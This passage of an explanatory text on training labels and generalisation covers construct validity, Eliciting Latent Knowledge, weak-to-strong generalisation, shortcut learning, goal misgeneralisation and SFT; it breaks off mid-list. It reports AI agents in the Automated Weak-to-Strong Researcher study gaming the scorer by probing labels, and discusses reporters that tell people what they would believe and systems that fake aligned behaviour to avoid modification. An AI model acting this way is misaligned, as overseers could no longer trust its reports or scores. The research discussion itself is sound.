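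Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity, and cost falls short on several. Cost reflects access to care as well as illness, so it lacks content validity, which requires a measure to cover the construct and nothing else. It also lacks predictive validity, because patients with equal predicted costs differed in health. Checking predictive validity means comparing predictions with related facts that the model did not use, whereas measuring accuracy on a test set means comparing them with more labels of the same kind.

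Arrests are an imperfect label for crime. COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes people arrested by mistake and leaves out those who committed a crime without being caught.

Suppose 20% of defendants in each of two equally large districts reoffend. Police catch half of the reoffenders in one district and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model without the district as an input gives everyone a risk of 7.5%. Adding the district makes the model better at predicting arrests, but it then gives defendants in one district twice the risk of those in the other, even though both groups are equally likely to reoffend. When the label is a proxy, more information can make a model worse at the intended task. *Risk scores,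 label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies for the health programme.

Comparing COMPAS with another risk tool might not expose the problem. Jacobs and Wallach warn that if both tools count arrests as crimes, their scores will probably agree and give false reassurance.

Researchers disagree about whether a validity check would have caught the error in the health programme. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a check would have caught the error, because they test cost as a measure of need. Both can be right, since cost measures use well but need badly. A validity check helps only if the developers have first written down what they want to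 measure.

### When the label records what a person believes

A label can also record someone's opinion about a fact. If the labeller can check the fact, the opinion is nearly always correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when a system knows things its labellers cannot check.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a thought experiment in which an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system looks for plans that lead to good-looking videos. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the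 swap somewhere in its internal calculations.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

Two different reporters would fit these labels. The "direct translator" reports the predictor's internal picture of the situation in human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and reports that.

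| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A fake replaces it undetectably | Yes | No | Yes |

Cases like the first two make up the training set. Both reporters answer all of them correctly, so the labels give both the same loss. The reporters disagree only about cases like the undetectable fake, where people most need the truth.

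Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose each reporter gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and the labeller is fooled in one of 100 training cases. The human simulator matches all 100 labels, so its average cross-entropy is 0.01. The direct translator gives the one wrong label a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to its total loss and raises its average to 0.056. Training would therefore push the system away from the truthful answer, as it did in the example of the pneumonia behind the heart.

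Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains even if every label is correct. They do not claim that training would produce the human simulator. They look for any plausible situation in which a training method fails, and reject the method if they find one. They justify this strictness by arguing that a method that works on today's systems might fail with little warning on more capable ones.

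### Why better-informed labellers are not enough

Collecting labels for harder cases does not rule out a reporter that simulates a human observer. To collect such labels, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the labels. Suppose the operator tampers with the camera through one of 100 possible software flaws. An observer who does not think of that flaw will give the wrong answer, and so will a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100 flaws can still match every label. It goes wrong only when the system exploits something that no person understands, and the training set has no such cases.

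AI assistants might teach the labellers enough about the world to label some of those cases too. But the reporter could then simulate the better-informed labellers. To label all of those cases, people would have to understand everything the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training a predictor takes much less computation than explaining its knowledge to people.

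They also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions. That model might have nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people could use it to predict the video but not to say whether the diamond was safe.

They conclude that labels alone are not enough in the worst case, and that training also needs some preference for the direct translator that does not depend on its answers. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals of this kind. One would reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator could ignore anything that does not affect the video. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It uses them to pick a situation that a person would consider consistent with the video and describes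 that situation, so its answers vary as required without tracking the truth.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a critic raises a different objection. Each reward strengthens particular calculations inside the network, the critic argues, so training does not simply select whichever behaviour would score best, and an imperfect judge does not necessarily rule out an honest reporter. This is a fair point against the view that the human simulator is inevitable, but it doesn't give developers a way to ensure that they get the direct translator, or to tell which reporter they have.

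### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Experiments can test part of this question by using a weak model in place of the human labeller. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on these labels, including the mistakes. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's performance.

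Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only reproduced the weak model's answers would have a PGR of zero.

A pretrained student model may outperform the supervisor that provides its labels, because it may already be able to tell good answers from bad ones. The labels then only have to indicate which task people want it to do. In almost every experiment, the student did outperform its supervisor, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

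| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Of the three tasks, the preference task is closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgements in the usual way would probably work poorly for systems much more capable than people.

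Adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer improved the results on language tasks. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the weak label is "no". With ordinary cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the score is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, a strong push towards "no". If half the loss treats the student's own "yes" as the label, the slope is the average of 0.9 and 0.9 − 1, or 0.4. The student can then keep a well-supported answer even when the weak label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

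The extra term made little difference on some datasets and lowered performance on others. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, improved results on chess but not on the preference task.

Burns and colleagues also found signs that the student was learning to predict its supervisor, as a human simulator would. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of their mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

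However, larger students copied fewer of the small model's mistakes than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This suggests that such mistakes are hard for a large model to imitate, at least with limited data.

That may not hold for human errors. Burns and colleagues point out that a language model trained on human writing probably represents well how people think, which would make a human labeller easier to predict than a small model. People can also do the tasks in the experiment, so the pretraining text probably contained many examples of good answers. A future system might have knowledge that no human text contains, and weak labels might not bring it out. Both differences make the experiment easier than the problem it is meant to model.

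### Results since 2025

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) examines when a student model can outperform the weaker model that labels its training data. For classification, it proves upper and lower bounds showing that the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit the student, and that training too long on weak labels does harm. For predicting numbers, it extends earlier work to prove that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree.

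A student model trained on a weaker model's labels can have a lower error than the weaker model. For example, two similar patients will each stay in hospital for 4 days, but the weak model labels them 7 and 5. If the student gives both the same prediction because they are similar, 6 fits the labels best under squared error. The weak model's squared errors add up to 9 + 1 = 10, and the student's add up to 4 + 4 = 8. The improvement of 2 equals the squared disagreement between the student and the labels, 1 + 1. Averaging removes the inconsistency between the labels, but the student still predicts two days too many for both patients because the labels are two days too high on average.

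The largest reported gains are in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion, mainly on choosing the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23% at best. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 were then given the same problem and reached 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

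Several of the agents' methods combine the weak labels with information already in the strong model. One, with a PGR of 78%, resembles Dawid and Skene's method of weighting annotators. It starts from the strong model's own prediction and estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong on each example. Suppose the strong model initially gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of reply B, and the weak model, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, chooses A. The combined odds are 4 × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of B. The student therefore trains on a label that gives B a probability of 73%, even though the weak model chose A.

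The 97% probably overstates how well such methods would work elsewhere. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some picked random starting points that happened to score well. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor and the strong model unnecessary. Wen and colleagues did not foresee any of this, and recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

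In their own tests of this kind, they applied two methods from the chat task to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's initial judgements were much worse.

They also tried the method with the 78% PGR on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The score improved by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, because they asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first.

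## Why correct labels do not settle what the system learns

Even if labels are correct and record exactly what people want to know, a system can learn different rules from them. Suppose all 1,000 of the hospital's labels are correct, but only the 50 pneumonia scans come from the ward whose scanner leaves a mark in the corner of the image. "Yes if the lungs are cloudy" and "yes if there is a mark in the corner" both match all 1,000 labels. The two rules have the same loss on the training set and give different answers only on scans outside it, such as a pneumonia scan from another ward.

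### Networks can memorise random labels

Some rules that fit the training labels don't work on new examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters still learned to match all of them, but it classified only 9.8% of test images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network again matched all the training labels and classified 86% of test images correctly. On ImageNet, a network matched 95% of more than a million random labels.

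Large networks can memorise random labels. This rules out a common explanation of why they do well on new images, which was that they lack the capacity to memorise and so have to find real patterns. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network can reproduce any labels for n examples if it has 2n + d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is about 103,000 parameters. No guarantee based only on the network and the training procedure can limit the gap between training and test accuracy on the true labels to less than 90 percentage points, because it must also hold for random labels, where the gap was that large. Standard techniques against overfitting do not explain why the gap is smaller for true labels either. Using two of them raised test accuracy only from 86% to 89%.

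Later theory looks at the particular rule that training finds. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a formula known for decades already covers the random-label result. Before seeing the data, give every possible rule h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

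One can halve the weight for each bit needed to store the rule. Suppose a network trained on the 50,000 true labels can be compressed to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With 99% confidence, its true error rate is then at most 24 percentage points above its training error rate. A network that has memorised random labels needs about 166,000 bits, because each random choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits. The bound then exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing about the true error rate.

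In Wilson's view, networks generalise because they can represent almost any rule but favour compressible ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, support this with experiments on yes-or-no logic functions. They estimated how strongly a network's design favours simple functions before training, and used that estimate to predict accurately which functions training would produce.

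Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this leaves the main question open. A rule that is short in one encoding can be long in another. For example, the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, yet they can fit arbitrary labels on any number of points. The formula holds for any weighting, so it cannot show that the rules someone calls simple are the ones that predict well, which depends on the data. The formula is still correct, and it can certify a compressible rule once training has found one, but it can't explain why real photographs allow such a rule.

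The formula also applies only to new inputs from the same source as the training set. The rule "yes if there is a mark in the corner" would fit in a few bytes, so it would get an excellent guarantee, but that guarantee would no longer apply once another ward used the software.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. Its simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs of values fit the early case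 counts equally well. But in the standard model of an epidemic, 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

To see whether large networks have the same problem, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model that had been trained on 300 million images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

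| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do better on the distorted ones, so a developer who picked the best copy on the usual test set would be choosing more or less at random with respect to distorted images.

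In another case, the researchers made 100 versions of a language model that scores how similar two sentences are. Every version's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each version score how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in each profession, while in others the correlation was only 0.3.

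D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures in which the unwanted rule earns a better test score. If doctors draw in ink around the moles they suspect, a model that uses the ink will score higher than one that doesn't, and every retrained copy should have the same fault. Where copies differ, a better model exists with an equally good test score, but the developers have no way to select it.

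### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. The identification codes on the tobacco documents were shortcuts. The mark on the hospital's scans was invented, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found real counterparts in 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of scans at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

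The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a model gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. It also scored much lower within each hospital, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Most of its advantage on the combined test came from recognising where a scan had been taken. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861.

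An experiment with artificial training sets makes the cause clearer. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

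The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on its own test set and the worse it did elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but in the two unequal sets they differ from the middle column by too much to be chance.

The network could identify the hospital partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have been enough, because when Zech and colleagues divided scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also distinguish emergency patients from those on the wards without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this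 only when they inspected the scans manually.

### Which rule a network learns

When several rules fit the labels, networks tend to learn the one that is easiest to pick up. The training step from the first section shows one reason. Suppose the scanner's mark registers as +2 on pneumonia scans and −2 on the rest, while cloudiness registers as only +0.5 and −0.5. Both predict the label perfectly. With both weights at 0, a pneumonia scan gets a probability of 0.5, so the slopes are −0.5 × 2 = −1 for the mark's weight and −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for cloudiness's weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.1 and 0.025. The mark then adds 0.2 to the scan's score, and cloudiness adds 0.0125, a sixteenth as much.

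Further steps keep that ratio. As the probability approaches the label, the corrections shrink towards zero, and cloudiness never gains as much influence as the mark. On a pneumonia scan without the mark, the mark feature is −2, so the answer will be "no". Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derived a related result for simple networks, showing that when a feature dominates the training set because most examples share it, it keeps a large influence on the output even after training ends.

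*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks' preference for simple features on images that always paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and a 1 with a photograph of a truck. The networks relied on the digit alone, and changing the photograph did not change their answers. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks do pick up the photograph. Keeping only the networks' strongest components makes this visible. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) steered networks towards either the digit or the photograph by changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input.

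What a system learns also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description's length in bits is the length of the rule plus the cross-entropy of each label given the rule. They count a rule as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. In their experiments, a network learned to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while a small watermark was reliable in training but took many examples to learn.

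With invented costs, the trade-off looks like this:

| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Bits per label | Shortest description with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | fewer than 5,000 examples |
| Shape of the digit | 1,100 | 0.3 | 5,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Shape and watermark | 11,100 | 0.2 | more than 100,000 examples |

Real networks switched rules at dataset sizes close to those the theory predicted, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed sizes. Adding data first moved the networks from relying on colour to relying on shape, as people wanted, and later from shape to the watermark, which would fail on digits from a new source. More data therefore helps only up to a point. However, the digits were artificial, with three cleanly separated clues, and Marty and colleagues expect real features to blend into one another.

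Networks can also rely on an easy feature when another would predict better. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images in which fine texture matters, such as tissue samples and fabrics. Networks relied mostly on smooth variations such as shading. Filtering these out and retraining raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. One of the datasets had 350,000 images, so scarce data alone does not explain the shortcut. On CIFAR-10, where the shape of the object matters more, filtering raised accuracy by only 0.6%.

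### From shortcuts to goals

Correct labels may also fail to teach an AI system what people value. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a system that rates possible outcomes and acts to bring about the one it rates highest. It learns its ratings from labelled cases, with happy people rated high and people in pointless suffering rated low. The simplest rule that fits these cases might be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable. A system with that rule could fill the world with mechanical dolls that say they are happy. All the labels would be correct, but the training data would lack a doll with a low rating because nobody had thought to include one.

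Soares compares this to an old machine learning parable about a classifier that appears to detect tanks hidden in woods but has actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Such a classifier makes mistakes, but a system that acts on its ratings would seek out the cases where the rule it learned differs from the intended goal. Soares suggests that a safe system would have to notice which features its labels leave open and ask about them. It would be hard for the system to know which of these features matter, so it might spend weeks asking about wind and altitude before asking whether the human-shaped things need brains.

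*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between two kinds of objective. The base objective is what training optimises, such as a low average loss. If the trained model itself searches for outputs that score well by some internal standard, that standard is its learned objective, which the paper calls the mesa-objective. Training favours models whose learned objective leads to low loss on the training inputs, and many different objectives could do that. The distinction applies only to models that carry out such a search, so the hospital's two-parameter model has no learned objective. How far larger networks have one is still disputed.

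Goal misgeneralisation is a related idea that is defined only by behaviour. It occurs when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

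*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that involved examples instead of rewards. The language model Gopher was shown several dialogues in which an assistant asks for the values of unknown variables and then works out a sum. When Gopher was given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often still asked a question first, such as what 6 was. The examples had fitted two rules equally well, one to ask for missing values and the other to ask at least one question.

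### Whether the training signal becomes the system's aim

A system might learn to pursue the training signal itself. Here, a system pursues something if it changes its behaviour in new circumstances to secure it. Soares argues that a sufficiently intelligent system trained on rewards would behave as intended only until it could seize control of the reward channel.

Turner (2022) disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that a reward is a quantity the training procedure uses to change the network's weights, strengthening whatever calculations led to the rewarded behaviour. An agent rewarded for putting away rubbish may come to care about tidy rooms, or may learn little more than a set of habits. It has never earned a reward by tampering with the reward counter, so training has not strengthened any tendency to tamper. The agent in the video game is consistent with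 this account, since it went to the end of the level even though the reward was no longer there.

A classifier never receives its loss as an input. The loss exists only in the training program, not in the software the hospital uses. The two weights that turn cloudiness into a probability have their values because those values gave a low loss, but nothing in the weights represents a loss.

But Turner restricts the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without a built-in planner. If designers build a system to predict the reward of each plan and carry out the best one, it aims for reward by design. More generally, the rule "do whatever will score well" fits every training example. A network that knows enough about how people produce labels could learn this rule, like the reporter that predicts the labeller. If a system trains on thousands of different tasks, this one rule might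 also be simpler than thousands of separate habits.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a further possibility, in which a system with some other objective pursues a low loss during training only because it expects people to change it otherwise. On the training inputs, nobody could tell this system from one that wants a low loss for its own sake, or from one that simply does the task. Turner's argument therefore shows only that training does not automatically make a low loss the system's aim. It doesn't rule out that this sometimes happens, and a low loss is no evidence either way.

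### How far the remedies go

The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the competing rules disagree. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, giving both hospitals the same pneumonia rate removed the benefit of recognising the hospital, and the AUC in Indiana rose from 0.641 to 0.732. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to head for the coin. Adding more examples is not enough if the rules agree on them, as both rules would still label another 10,000 scans from the ward with the mark correctly.

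However, someone has to know which features to vary, and varying them can introduce new patterns. In *RoentMod* (2026), Cooke, Jung and colleagues used an image generator to add a single disease to real chest X-rays, then trained a network on the edited and original scans together. Its AUC improved by 3% to 19% on data like its training set, and by 1% to 11% for five of six conditions on scans from elsewhere. But because every edited scan had only one disease added, the network learned to underestimate the chance of a second. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) also found that networks can do worse on one group than another if its examples are harder to learn, even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut.

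A second remedy changes the loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training set into groups, such as water birds photographed on land, and minimise the average loss of the group with the highest loss. Suppose 5 of the hospital's 1,000 scans show pneumonia without the mark. A model that relies on the mark has a loss of 3 on each of those and 0.1 on each of the others, for an average of 0.11. A model that relies on the lungs has a loss of 0.2 on every scan. Ordinary training favours the first model because its average loss is lower. Worst-group training favours the second because its worst group has a loss of 0.2, compared with 3 for the first.

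This works only if the network doesn't memorise the five exceptions. A network that can fit random labels can bring every group's training loss close to zero while still relying on the mark for new scans, which leaves the method almost nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found this problem and had to limit how closely the network fit the training data, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With that addition, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. The method also requires people to identify the groups in advance and label them.

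Stress tests can reveal an unwanted rule even when developers can't yet prevent it. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: scoring each subgroup separately, scoring the model on data that differ in a chosen way, and changing one feature of an input to see whether the output changes. Cooke and colleagues used the third kind with their edited scans. In one widely trained model, adding an unrelated disease to a clear scan raised the predictions for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the edits often also enlarged the heart, which could justify part of the change.

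Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images to check whether networks still recognised a disease without the relevant area. The test gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but measuring accuracy this way can miss shortcuts, as it did for the eye disease glaucoma. Testing at another hospital exposed the problem in Zech and colleagues' study, but it does not reveal a shortcut that works the same way everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network that looks for tubes can do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients. Separately trained copies of a model can also differ in ways the usual test does not show, so developers have to repeat the stress tests every time they retrain.

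## Teaching language models by demonstration

Most of the examples so far have had short labels, such as a yes or no, a category, or a number of days. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the label is a demonstration, a complete answer that may run to thousands of words. The loss is still cross-entropy, applied to one token at a time.

### The loss on a demonstration

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer health questions briefly. One training example pairs the prompt "Which organ does pneumonia affect?" with the demonstration "The lungs". If each word is one token and a special marker ends the answer, the model must predict three tokens.

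From the prompt alone, it gives "The" a probability of 0.3. From the prompt followed by "The", it gives "lungs" 0.9, and from the prompt followed by "The lungs", it gives the end marker 0.8. The loss is the sum over the three tokens, −ln 0.3 − ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, or about 1.53. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, write the general form as

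loss = −Σ ln P(token t of the demonstration | prompt and the demonstration's tokens before t).

The model takes the prompt's tokens as input, but the training program masks them out of the loss because the aim is to teach the model to answer questions, not to write them.

Each prediction also starts from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, even if the model would have written something else. Suppose the demonstration begins with "The", but the model gives "Pneumonia" the highest probability, 0.6, as the first word. The training program still puts "The" in front of the second prediction. Training on the first prediction pushes the score of "Pneumonia" down, with a slope of 0.6, although "Pneumonia affects the lungs" is just as correct.

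The three losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole demonstration, so the training signal depends on how likely the model is to write that exact text, not on how good its answers are. A model that writes "Pneumonia affects the lungs" 99% of the time and "The lungs" 1% of the time is always right, but its loss on the demonstration "The lungs" is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. A model that writes "The lungs" half the time and "The heart" the other half is wrong half the time, yet its loss is only 0.69.

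In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) found that perplexity, a measure based on the average loss per token, did not track the quality of the model's answers. To decide how long to train, they instead picked a version of the model by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

Training a model on several good answers to the same prompt helps somewhat. RRV and colleagues had a small model write up to 64 correct solutions to each of 7,112 school mathematics problems, using different approaches, then trained the model on these solutions. Its average accuracy on six harder tests fell from 11.1% to 9.3% with one solution per problem, but rose to 11.5% with up to 64. Factors other than variety also matter, since an older method that does not ask for different approaches reached 13.0%, although it barely raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

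### When the model continues its own text

When a model answers a real user, it has no demonstration to follow, so it predicts each token from the ones it has already written. If it writes a wrong word early on, it has to continue a text unlike those it was trained on. The model causes this distribution shift itself, and *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) uses the common name for it, exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) adds that SFT treats all the preceding steps as correct, so the model never learns to recover from a failure.

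Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how mistakes compound in systems that copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car. Let ε be the system's error rate in situations the expert gets into, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the system somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong. The chance that this first mistake happens at any given step is at most about ε, and it can lead to up to T mistakes, so the expected number of extra mistakes over all T steps is at most T × ε × T, or T²ε.

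With an error rate of 1% over 10 steps, the bound is one mistake. Over 100 steps it is 100² × 0.01 = 100 mistakes, so it no longer rules out getting every step wrong. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number over 100 steps would be one. Real tasks can fall anywhere between one and 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a formula from an earlier example of sequence prediction, which comes to about 29 mistakes over 100 steps at the same error rate.

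Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels for the situations that the learner gets into:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it meets.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the right action.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The bound becomes uTε plus a constant. ε is the error rate that a single learner can achieve on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1 and ε is still 1%, the bound for 100 steps is one mistake plus the constant. But u can be as large as T when a mistake can't be undone, and then DAgger's bound is no better than the original. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to T.

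Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart racing game. With ordinary supervised training, more laps of expert driving did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a system trained only on its play got stuck whenever it ended up right against one. The gain was smaller on a task closer to language, reading handwritten words one letter at a time with the previous guess as a clue, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

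### Whether errors must grow with length

The T²ε bound is derived from an error rate per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the whole sequence instead and reaches a more favourable result for the log loss, or cross-entropy.

Suppose the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a prompt, and the model's summed loss on that answer is 0.1. The model then has a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of writing the whole answer correctly. This holds even when the model works from its own tokens, because they match the demonstrator's until it departs from the demonstration. Later errors can affect only the other 10% of its answers, however long they are.

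The question is then whether the summed loss stays small as answers get longer. Foster and colleagues prove that the model's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest possible total reward for an answer, M is the number of different models that training could return, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the answer does not appear. With 10,000 demonstrations, a million possible models and a δ of 5%, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of the highest reward, whether the answers have ten tokens or ten thousand.

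The result has conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the demonstrator exactly.
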